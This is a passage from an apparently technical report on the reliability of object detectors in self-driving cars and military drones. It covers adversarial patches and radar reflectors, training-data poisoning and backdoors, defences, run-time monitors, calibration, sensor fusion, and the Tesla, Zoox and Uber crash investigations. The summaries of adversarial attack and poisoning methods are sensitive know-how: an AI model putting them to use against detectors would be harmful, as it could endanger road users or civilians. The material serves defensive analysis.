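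Earlier studies assumed that the attacker knew the angle from which the radar would view the target. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, dropped this assumption and searched for reflector arrangements that work from many angles. In simulation, four reflectors on and around a target misled a standard recognition network 69.1% of the time. However, the attacker had a copy of the network, and Lemeire and colleagues point out that nobody has physically demonstrated this kind of attack on a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) system.

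Jamming is another possible route. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) designed a patch that weakens part of the image. They suggest that a jammer might reproduce this effect, but they have not tried it. Radar reconnaissance is still an attractive target because people find SAR images hard to interpret. An analyst who would notice stripes on a truck may miss a few extra bright points.

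### Poisoned training data

A poisoning attack places misleading examples in a network's training data. One version, a backdoor, teaches the network to respond to a chosen trigger. In a 2017 experiment, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a network to classify stop signs as speed limit signs whenever they had a particular small sticker on them. The network performed normally on signs without the sticker, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

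An enemy may be able to poison military data without access to anyone's computers. Goodwin and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence laboratory, point out that in missile defence the enemy controls what its opponent's radars observe during missile tests. It could show them misleading signatures for years and use different ones in war.

If engineers retrain a drone's detector on battlefield video of striped military lorries, it may learn to treat stripes as a sign of a military vehicle. An enemy could then paint stripes on old lorries to attract attacks, and civilian lorries with bold stripes would also be in danger. Adding images of striped civilian vehicles to the training data would reduce the risk. Developers can also record where each image came from and test the network on data from an independent source.

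### What defences achieve

The most established defence is adversarial training. At each step, software looks for the worst small change to a training image, and the network then learns from the altered version:

minimise over w the average of [ max L(f(x + δ), y) over all |δᵢ| ≤ ε ],

where w stands for the weights. If each search takes ten steps, training costs roughly eleven times as much. Accuracy can suffer too. In a 2017 experiment with small photographs, Madry and colleagues saw accuracy on unaltered images fall from about 95% to 87%, and a strong attack still reduced it to 46%. Later networks do better, but a gap remains.

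Goodwin and colleagues applied adversarial training to radar by altering the received signal before the software turned it into an image. They report that both robustness and accuracy improved, although they expect a trade-off between the two in general. Their targets were simulated cones, cylinders and other simple shapes, so the improvements may not extend to tanks. Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. A network trained to resist faint changes to every pixel can still fail when a sticker completely changes a few pixels.

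Patch detection searches an image for suspicious regions, such as areas of dense, unnatural texture that have an unusually large effect on the detector's output. The software covers these regions and runs the detector again. This works better against the noisy patterns of early attacks than against pictures that resemble ordinary street art. The software can also cover a harmless poster or part of a real pedestrian, so testers should count the objects that the detector misses because of the defence.

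Certified defences come with a mathematical guarantee. In randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, software adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote on the class. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class receives a share p of the votes, no change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58 on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Spread over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that allows less than half a brightness level per value. A sticker that turns 1,000 values from black to white makes a change of about 32, far outside the guarantee.

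Masking gives a guarantee that suits stickers better. The software covers different parts of the image in turn, with masks large enough that at least one hides the whole patch. If the network gives the right answer under every pair of masks, no patch of that size can change the final result. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) certified 62% of test photographs against a square patch covering 2% of the image. The method requires dozens of extra runs per image, and its guarantee assumes a limit on the patch's size, so it does not extend to a truck striped from end to end. The guarantee also applies only to classifying whole photographs. Guarantees for detectors are harder because the patch may cover much of a small object.

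Defences without a guarantee need to be tested by an attacker who knows how they work. Otherwise the test shows only that the defence stops existing attacks. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried to test them against informed attackers. *AD²* (2026), which detects interference with a car's camera signal, performed well in simulation, but only against attackers who did not know of it. In a fair test, the attacker has the network's weights, the defence's code and time to adapt.

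### How much the threat matters

Investigators do not appear to have blamed any confirmed road crash on an adversarial pattern. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can remove it or cover it with a bag, which also deceives human drivers. Even a successful attack on a detector may not change how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection could still have no effect once tracking, planning and control were running.

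The lack of crashes is weaker evidence than it seems, because investigators may not look for a pattern that someone has since removed. Some production cars are vulnerable, since the two attacks hid Car 2's stop sign in every run and the false signs worked in 97% of runs. This is a reason to test complete road vehicles against known attacks, but the evidence does not justify giving those tests priority over tests for darkness or a child stepping out from behind a van.

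In war, the enemy always has a motive to deceive the detector, and paint is cheap enough to be worth using even if it saves only a few trucks. The enemy can also recover crashed drones, and the one from the Zaporizhzhia petrol station strike still held readable code. An army that extracts a network's weights can design patterns against that network directly, rather than hope that patterns designed on another network will also fool it. Military testers should assume that the enemy will get the weights, and test each new version of the detector against patterns designed on a copy of it.

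## Detecting at run time that the network is unreliable

Testing cannot cover everything a detector will meet, such as every fog bank, new vehicle or repainted truck. Engineers therefore add a run-time monitor, which is software that estimates whether the detector's output can be trusted. When the monitor raises an alarm, a car can slow down or ask its driver to take over, and a weapon can abort its attack or refer the target to an analyst. The simplest monitor uses the confidence score that every detector already produces, but this works only if the score matches how often the detector is right.

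### Calibration

In a calibrated detector, nine in ten of the reports with a score of 0.9 are right. To check this, engineers run the detector on labelled images, sort its reports into groups by score and compare each group's average score with the share that is correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |score_b − correct_b|,

where n_b is the number of reports in group b and N is the total. Here is an invented example with 1,000 reports:

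| Reports | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.81 |

The error is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.13 + 0.5 × 0.14, or about 0.12. The usual repair, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw number z by a constant T before converting it to a score:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

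The last column uses T = 2. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled images they kept out of training. Changing T doesn't alter the weights or the order of the reports, so average precision hardly changes. In 2017 Guo, Pleiss and colleagues used this method to cut one image classifier's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Calibration covers only the objects that a detector reports, so a detector that misses half of all pedestrians can still be perfectly calibrated. Temperature scaling also depends on the images used to choose the temperature, T. Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that it worked well on familiar images but got worse as they corrupted the images more.

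### The Air Force's confident error

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Engineers first gave the program data from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence in its answers was 90%. Defense One reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

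These are rough figures from a speech, given without the number of images or the scoring method. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the account doesn't show which change caused the failure, though Simpson blamed the training data.

Temperature scaling could not have corrected an error this large in a detector that uses the formula above. Dividing z by a positive number never changes its sign, so a score of 0.9 can fall towards 0.5 but not below it. Other methods can shift scores further, but they need labelled images from the new sensor, and anyone with those images would already know that the program was failing.

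A much simpler check might have warned the operators that the program had never trained on such a view. They knew which sensor they were using and roughly where it was pointing, and software could have compared both with the training data, as Shaya proposes for radar angles.

### Ensembles

Another way to detect an unreliable score is to train several networks from different random starting weights and compare their outputs. Suppose five networks give a pedestrian scores of 0.91, 0.88, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.89. The standard deviation is about 0.02, so they agree closely. If they give another object scores of 0.95, 0.30, 0.80, 0.15 and 0.60, the standard deviation is 0.30, and the monitor raises an alarm.

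In the comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles of networks gave the most reliable confidence scores on corrupted images, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit. Their calibration still worsened as the corruption increased. Five networks also need about five times the computing power of one, which a small drone may not have. Another method trains and stores only one network and runs it several times with random parts switched off.

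An ensemble can reveal some misses, because one network may detect an object that the others do not. But the networks usually share training data and always receive the same image, so they can also miss the same objects. Suppose each of five networks misses 10 of 100 pedestrians, 6 because glare hides them and 4 more or less by chance. The chance misses differ from network to network, so comparing the outputs exposes most of them. All five networks miss the 6 pedestrians hidden by glare, so the comparison does not reveal those misses.

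### Features unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike anything in the training data. One common method uses the features inside the network. Engineers record the features of many training objects and calculate their average μ and covariance Σ, which describes how they vary together. In use, the monitor calculates how far a new object's features f lie from the average for each class:

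D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations between the object's value and the class average. If pedestrians average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, an object with a value of 7 is 6 standard deviations away, so D is 6. The monitor raises an alarm if the object is too far from every class. It can miss a wild boar, because a network trained on dogs may give a boar nearly the same features as a dog.

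Du, Wang and colleagues tested such monitoring on detectors in 2022. They trained a detector on BDD100K driving images, then showed it everyday photographs chosen to contain none of its classes. Their own method, VOS, generates artificial outliers among the features during training, so that the network learns where familiar objects end. They set each monitor to flag 5% of familiar objects by mistake:

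| Monitor | Unfamiliar objects flagged, COCO photographs | Unfamiliar objects flagged, OpenImages photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class score only | 19% | 21% |
| VOS | 56% | 64% |

In 2023 Wilson, Fischer and colleagues reported a larger gain from using features in the layers that react most strongly to unusual inputs. In one test with everyday photographs, their monitor flagged 82% of unfamiliar objects, compared with 52% for VOS, again at a 5% false-alarm rate. That rate is still high for a car, because if the detector reports 20 objects per frame, the monitor wrongly flags one per frame on average.

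These rates are inexact because, as He, Wu and colleagues found in 2025, about 13% of the objects detected in the supposedly unfamiliar test images belonged to familiar classes. They also retrained a detector to give unfamiliar objects low scores and added a filter, which together cut false reports of such objects by 88% on a driving benchmark. This is clearly an improvement for a weapon, which is less likely to misidentify an unfamiliar lorry as a launcher, but it may be the wrong remedy for a car, because the detector may no longer report an unfamiliar animal that it used to call a dog.

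### Conformal prediction

None of these methods guarantees an error rate. Conformal prediction does, by measuring past errors on labelled examples and adding a margin large enough to cover most of them. For a detector's boxes, it works like this:

1. Collect n labelled pedestrians that the detector found, none of them from the training data.
2. For each one, measure how far the true box extends beyond the predicted box on the worst side.
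3. Sort these errors and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the tolerated failure rate.
4. Widen every new box by that amount on all sides.

With 999 pedestrians and α = 0.1, the margin is the 900th smallest error. If that error is 12 pixels, a box widened by 12 pixels on each side will contain all of a newly detected pedestrian at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds for any network, but a badly trained one needs wide margins. Andéol, Fel and colleagues applied this kind of method to railway signals in 2023.

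The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the new example and the calibration examples were equally likely to arrive in any order. Calibrating a detector in July and using it in November fog violates this assumption. Calibrating on a thousand frames from one drive may also violate it, because those frames resemble each other more than they resemble frames from the next drive. Patel and Jung encountered a similar problem when they transferred cut-offs from clear weather to rain.

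The 90% is also an average over all pedestrians. If 5% of pedestrians are children and the boxes cover them only 60% of the time, 91.6% coverage for adults still gives 90% overall. Developers can calibrate the boxes separately for children, but they then need enough labelled images of children.

A related method, conformal risk control, can limit misses. For a tolerated miss rate α, engineers look for a confidence threshold at which

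(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 calibration encounters and a limit of 2%, the detector may miss at most 19. If it produces no box at any threshold for 30 of the pedestrians, no setting meets the limit. Developers can then learn before release that they need a better detector, but the method can't identify which pedestrian a moving car has just missed.

### Checking the sensor image

A monitor can also check the image directly, without using the detector. It can count the pixels that are at their maximum value because of bright light, measure how sharp the edges are, or look for a patch that stays the same while the car moves, which suggests dirt on the lens.

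Fog can be measured from objects of known contrast, such as lane markings. Since contrast falls as e^(−βd), comparing similar markings at two distances gives

β = ln(c₁/c₂) / (d₂ − d₁).

If the markings keep 67% of their contrast at 20 metres and 37% at 50 metres, β is about 0.02 per metre and visibility is 3/β, or 150 metres. The car can compare this distance with the visibility at which its detector passed its tests, and slow down if the current visibility is lower. On a road without markings, it needs another reference.

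Image-quality checks work even if the detector reports nothing. However, the network can still fail on a sharp image, as it might with a striped truck or a boar. The checks can also cause needless stops by flagging poor images that are good enough for the network.

### When there is no box to examine

Most monitors that check a network's confidence scores or internal features do so only for objects the network reports, so they can't flag a pedestrian it misses. They would have given little warning in the night-time tests by Mahin and colleagues, where the errors caused by darkness were mainly missed objects.

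In 2019, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub trained a second network to find traffic signs that a detector had missed, using the detector's internal features. On two datasets, at a setting that caught 80% of the missed signs, about 90% of the second network's alarms were correct. That precision would fall with a better detector, because there would be fewer real misses but not necessarily fewer false alarms. Because the second network relies on the detector's features, it can recover a sign that the detector's last layers rejected, but not one that glare removed from the image.

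Tracking objects between frames can also reveal detector failures. If a vehicle 40 metres ahead disappears from the object list without leaving the lane or passing behind anything, the detector has probably lost it. Tracking can't reveal an object that the detector never found, so the car also needs an image check or a second sensor with different weaknesses.

### Tesla's degradation detection system

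The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating an image check of this kind in about 3.2 million Teslas. The cars can run Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to watch the road at all times. In mid-2021 Tesla began to replace cameras and radar with cameras alone, a choice that engineers still dispute. It also developed a degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update. The system is meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view, and to warn the driver in time.

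On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD was in a fatal crash in reduced visibility. CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies the victim as a pedestrian and the car as a 2021 Model Y. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. These dates come from NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation.

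The earlier stage of NHTSA's investigation began in October 2024 with four crashes and an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. By 18 March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured, and had upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002) covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The detector and its monitor relied on the same cameras, so glare could make the detector miss a vehicle and also prevent the monitor from raising an alarm.

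It is unclear whether the update would have solved the problem. Tesla's own analysis indicated only that it "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and had concerns about both the original and updated systems. It also suspected that the count missed some crashes, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling had prevented a uniform search. Calculating a failure rate would require such a search and the number of miles driven in poor visibility.

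Tesla says it handles glare with "direct photon counting". When an analyst asked about sun glare, fog and dust on an investors' call in April 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that glare does not blind the cameras (transcribed in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). He said that ordinary cameras pass the sensor's readings through an image processor, which washes out the picture when the camera faces the sun, and that Tesla bypasses this processor. According to Musk, the car can then drive almost straight at the sun, and can see in fog probably slightly better than an average person.

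Part of Musk's claim is plausible, though he gave no detection rates. Raw readings distinguish more levels of brightness than a processed picture, so they can preserve a faint outline that processing would lose. If a pixel collects 10,000 photons, random variation is about √10,000 = 100 photons, or 1%, well below the 16% contrast that a pedestrian 93 metres away keeps when visibility is 150 metres. But a pixel saturated by sunlight records no further detail, and light scattered by a dirty windscreen obscures the scene before the sensor measures it.

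On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked for every test of photon counting in reduced visibility, and for Tesla's assessment of whether photon counting would have helped in each crash. It also asked how far FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction, alert the driver and hand over control. Another request was for the reason Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed its chime.

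One NHTSA request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. In Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Fred Lambert infers that the document almost certainly contains analysis showing that radar detects situations that cameras miss. This is a guess from the title, because the document is not public.

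Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026. Electrek explains that an engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA closes a case or presses for a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October, still treats the investigation as open and lists no recall from it.

### Zoox and the smoke

Driverless cars need visibility monitors even more, because nobody on board can take over. On 20 June 2026 an empty robotaxi from Amazon-owned Zoox drove into heavy smoke at a fire. *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*, in The Next Web, gives the location as Las Vegas. The smoke hid the emergency scene, which had no cones around it. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with a remote employee guiding it. Nobody was hurt.

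Zoox recalled the software in all 105 affected vehicles. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the company says the software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes. It left the space for the cause blank. Zoox found no other event of this kind. It first took extra measures to keep its cars away from fires, which it reported to NHTSA on 8 July, and then released new software on 15 July.

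Zoox's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, but they still need to recognise smoke. Smoke can also signal an emergency scene, where a car should not drive among firefighters and hoses even if it can detect every object. A week before the recall became public, the top US road safety official warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

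### Choosing when to raise the alarm

Every monitor needs a threshold. Suppose a car meets 20 stretches of dangerously poor visibility in 1,000 hours, and its developers can choose among these invented settings:

| Setting | Dangerous stretches caught in time | Needless alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 19 | 400 | 5% |
| Medium | 16 | 40 | 29% |
| Insensitive | 10 | 2 | 83% |

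The sensitive setting interrupts the journey about every two and a half hours, nearly always unnecessarily. A driver may learn to ignore these interruptions, and a driverless car that keeps stopping on a motorway creates a new danger. The insensitive setting gives no timely warning in half of the dangerous stretches.

The best setting depends on how much harm a missed stretch does compared with a needless alarm. Moving from the sensitive to the medium setting adds 3 missed stretches and removes 360 needless alarms, so it is worthwhile if a missed stretch does less than 120 times the harm of a needless alarm. Moving from the medium to the insensitive setting adds 6 missed stretches and removes only 38 needless alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a missed stretch does less than about 6 times the harm.

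Waiting for more evidence also reduces needless alarms, but the car travels further before the alarm sounds. If the monitor waits for three seconds of poor visibility, a car at 110 km/h travels 92 metres before the alarm, almost its whole stopping distance. If the driver then takes two seconds to look up and brake, the car travels another 61 metres.

NHTSA is looking for signs of this trade-off at Tesla. It asked for the thresholds and the counts of correct and false alarms for two versions of the monitor, and for the number of training examples showing fog, glare and dust. It also asked about every change since April 2023 intended to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and about any resulting loss in the system's ability to detect real hazards.

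A designer can ease the trade-off with two thresholds. Slowing down does little harm, so a car can slow at the first sign of fog and stop only on stronger evidence. A drone in terminal guidance can only continue or break off once its radio link has failed. Hitting the wrong target usually does more harm than missing the right one, so the drone needs a sensitive monitor, whereas a gun that defends troops against incoming drones may need a less sensitive one.

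## Adding sensors, tracking and human supervisors

A run-time monitor can raise an alarm, but it cannot find a pedestrian the detector missed. Designers therefore add other sensors, software that tracks objects over time, and human supervisors. Each addition helps only to the extent that it works when the detector fails.

### Early and late fusion

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one list of objects. In early fusion, one network receives all the data, such as camera and lidar features laid over the same bird's-eye grid. In late fusion, each sensor has its own network, and a separate program merges the networks' lists.

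Early fusion can detect an object when the evidence from each sensor is too weak on its own. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat appears as a faint outline in the camera image and as seven lidar points. If each sensor's own network gives her a score of 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, neither network lists her as a detection, so late fusion has nothing to merge. A network that receives the outline and the points together may score her well above 0.5. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the nuScenes dataset that are consistent with this. A camera detector had a mean average precision of 55.0 and a lidar detector 65.5. Merging their scores gave 66.7, while four networks that fused the features scored between 67.3 and 72.1.

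A fused network can come to depend on one sensor. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports that fused detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.70 out of 1 on its measures with lidar alone, and between 0.01 and 0.42 with cameras alone, although a network built for cameras can do better than that on the same dataset. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that combining camera, radar and lidar in this way gives overlapping fields of view but no independence. A car with three kinds of sensor may still have only one channel, which mud on a lens can disrupt.

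### What a second channel buys

Suppose instead that a car has two separate channels, each of which misses 1% of objects, and that it responds if either reports something. If the misses are independent, both channels miss 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01% of objects. If a tenth of each channel's misses share a cause, the figure is about 0.11%. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the general formula for two equally good channels that rarely fail,

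p_both ≈ ρ·p + p²,

where p is each channel's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With ρ = 0.1 and p = 0.01, the shared part contributes 0.1% and the independent part only 0.01%. The second channel cuts misses ninefold instead of a hundredfold, and almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared causes.

A correlation of 0.1 between errors would be a good result. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and everyday objects, and found correlations between 0.57 and 0.74. Changing the networks' design or starting weights hardly changed the correlation. Training the two networks on different images lowered it from 0.71 to 0.58 for letters, where each network was wrong about 10% of the time. At that correlation, both would be wrong on about 6% of letters, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Showing the networks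 different views of the same object lowered the correlation more, but did not make their errors independent. The study used toy problems and did not test real cameras against lidar.

Cao and colleagues did. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The last column here multiplies the two miss rates:

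| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

The miss rates are far higher than would be acceptable in a commercial car, partly because they include largely hidden objects and badly misplaced boxes. How often both sensors missed the same object matters more than the individual rates. Within 10 metres, this happened nearly twice as often as would be expected by chance, a correlation of about 0.16. That is well below the correlations for two networks given the same image, so adding a different sensor seems to help more than adding a different network.

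Conditions in the scene can make several sensors fail together. A parked van hides a child from every sensor on the roof, and thick fog weakens both camera images and lidar echoes. Training can also cause shared failures. If annotators skip people in wheelchairs, the camera and lidar networks both learn to ignore them. According to Werling and colleagues, radar and lidar can both miss a stationary object because their algorithms struggle to separate it from the background. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes faults that arise before fusion, such as a frozen camera frame, a delay or a misaligned sensor. At 110 km/h, a delay of a tenth of a second shifts a stopped car by 3 metres in one sensor's data, while each sensor still appears to work normally.

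Independence would also greatly reduce the testing needed. Showing directly that a system misses at most 0.01% of objects takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss, but showing that one channel misses at most 1% takes only about 300. However, Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation between channels is low enough takes roughly as much data as testing the whole system directly. Developers who rely on the smaller tests therefore have to justify assuming independence by explaining how the sensors work, and a reviewer should ask for the list of shared causes of failure they considered.

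### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Tesla argues that because people drive with their eyes, a good enough network can drive with cameras alone. It also argues that extra sensors can do harm, because the software has to decide which reading to use when they disagree. In August 2025 Elon Musk wrote that lidar and radar reduce safety because of this "sensor contention". Waymo and other developers that combine cameras, lidar and radar answer that the sensors rely on different physics and so fail in different conditions.

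When channels disagree, designers must trade false alarms against missed objects. Suppose two channels make independent errors, and each misses 1% of objects and raises one false alarm in 100 hours. If the car brakes when either channel reports an object, it has two false alarms in 100 hours. If it waits for both to agree, it has almost none but misses nearly 2% of objects, more than one channel alone. Adding a third such channel and requiring any two to agree reduces the misses to about 0.03%.

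Some evidence from the road supports Tesla's side. In 2021 Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, showed recordings of a car slowing for a bridge because its radar could not distinguish the bridge from a stopped vehicle. Tesla chose the examples and gave no error rates. Kidd and Spivey's night-time braking tests provide better evidence. The Subaru, which relies on a pair of forward cameras, avoided the mannequin in nearly every trial, while the Honda and the Mazda, which have forward radar as well as cameras, usually hit it. These results show that good cameras with good software can outperform a poor combination of sensors.

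The results from Cao and colleagues favour using lidar alongside cameras. Lidar found 42% of the objects that the camera detector missed, including 36% of the missed pedestrians. The camera also found objects that lidar missed, mostly small ones: 16.8% of traffic cones were found only by the camera, compared with 2.9% of trucks. Most of the objects found only by the camera were between 10 and 30 metres away, closer than engineers often assume. At that range, the lidar points have already thinned out but the image is still sharp. The camera detector was a research model, and Tesla's may be much better.

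In the Tempe crash, which happened at night, radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and lidar 5.2 seconds before, according to NTSB. In the recording from the car's forward camera, she became visible only about 2 seconds before impact, when the car was some 40 metres away. Stopping at the system's braking limit took about 28 metres, so a camera-only car with that view would have had roughly half a second to react before it had to brake. However, a recording can show less than the sensor measured, and newer cameras are more sensitive in the dark.

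None of this evidence compares two cars that differ only in their sensors, but it suggests that the arguments for and against a second kind of sensor concern different problems. Contention is a fault in how software merges data, and engineers can redesign that software. If a camera receives no usable light from a pedestrian, the software has no data from which to detect that person, as the glare and fog crashes in the federal investigation of Tesla illustrate. The argument for a second kind of sensor is the stronger one for a driverless car, because there is no driver to take over.

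### Following an object from frame to frame

For each object, a tracker stores a position x and a velocity v, and predicts that after a time Δt the object will be at x + v·Δt. It then looks for a new detection near that point and moves its estimate part of the way towards that detection. If the detector misses the object for a few frames, the tracker can still estimate its position by extending the prediction.

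Measuring velocity accurately requires positions spread over time. If each lidar position is off by about 10 centimetres, the difference between two positions is off by about 14 centimetres. Over a tenth of a second, that produces a velocity error of 1.4 metres per second, as large as walking speed. Over a full second, the error shrinks to 0.14 metres per second. A tracker that loses an object's history therefore cannot distinguish a person standing still from one crossing the road.

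Uber's software threw that history away each time the label changed. NTSB's reconstruction shows the effect:

| Seconds before impact | Sensor and label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar: vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Lidar: other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Lidar: vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Lidar: vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar: switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
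| 2.6 | Lidar: bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Lidar: bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Lidar: other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Lidar: bicycle | In the car's lane |

The second row shows the contention that Tesla warns about. Radar had already estimated the woman's speed, but when lidar took over, the software treated her as a new object and had no speed for her. The labels also made her path harder to predict. The software assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would travel along it, and that anything labelled "other" would stay put. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only after labelling her a pedestrian continuously, which it never did.

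An object had moved steadily across the road for more than four seconds, so even without identifying the object, a tracker could have predicted that it would enter the car's lane. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking system, which used a camera and radar and worked independently of Uber's system, but Uber had switched it off. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars shared frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and struck her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the real number of avoided collisions might be lower.

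### Slowing, stopping and breaking off

When a monitor raises an alarm or the channels disagree, the system needs a safe response. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, lists three: resolve the failure, switch to a safer backup, or return control to a person. Giving less weight to a sensor that is likely to be wrong is one way to resolve a failure, and it improved a fused detector by 4.6% in Kuhn's tests.

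Kuhn also trained networks on recordings of earlier failures to predict when a test car would have to hand back control. The networks predicted over 86% of these events seven seconds ahead, with false alarms in just under 15% of uneventful sequences. If one sequence in a thousand ended in a failure, more than 99% of the warnings would be false, so a warning could justify slowing the car but not stopping it.

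A car that loses its main detector still has to sense the road while it stops. Braking gently at 3 m/s² from 110 km/h takes about 10 seconds and 156 metres, and reaching the hard shoulder means crossing lanes that the car must monitor. The car therefore needs either a simpler sensing channel that can guide it to a halt, or a speed low enough to stop within the stretch of road it last detected as clear.

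A late response is still worthwhile, because braking can reduce the speed of a collision it can't prevent. Uber's software braked hard only if that would prevent the collision; otherwise it planned to slow gradually and sound an alert. With 23 metres left, braking as hard as the system allowed would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 16 mph, ignoring the time the brakes need to build up force. Uber has since removed this restriction.

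A drone in terminal guidance has fewer choices. If its software takes control 500 metres from the target and it flies at 30 metres per second, it has about 17 seconds to break off. It must then climb away and circle, or come down somewhere harmless, still carrying its explosive. Someone has to choose that place before launch, because nobody can do so after the radio link fails. Since a wrong strike usually does more harm than a missed one, the software should break off unless the target stays confirmed.

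### Drivers who are supposed to be watching

The Tempe car had a human supervisor with a clear view through the windscreen and full authority to brake. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds. Uber had previously put two people in each car but removed the second. It could have checked the recordings of its operators but rarely did.

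Supervision worked as intended earlier on the same trip. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. At 44 mph, a car covers 59 metres in that time. In the emergency, the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact, because the software gave no warning when it first detected the danger.

Experiments suggest that 3 seconds is fairly quick for a driver to take over. In 2017 Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a motorway simulator to take over from an automated car at 70 mph, with no emergency and no deadline. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and generally took longer if they had been reading. The car would have travelled about 60 metres in the shortest case and 800 in the longest. People react faster in an emergency, but a planner designed for the average driver will fail with slow ones.

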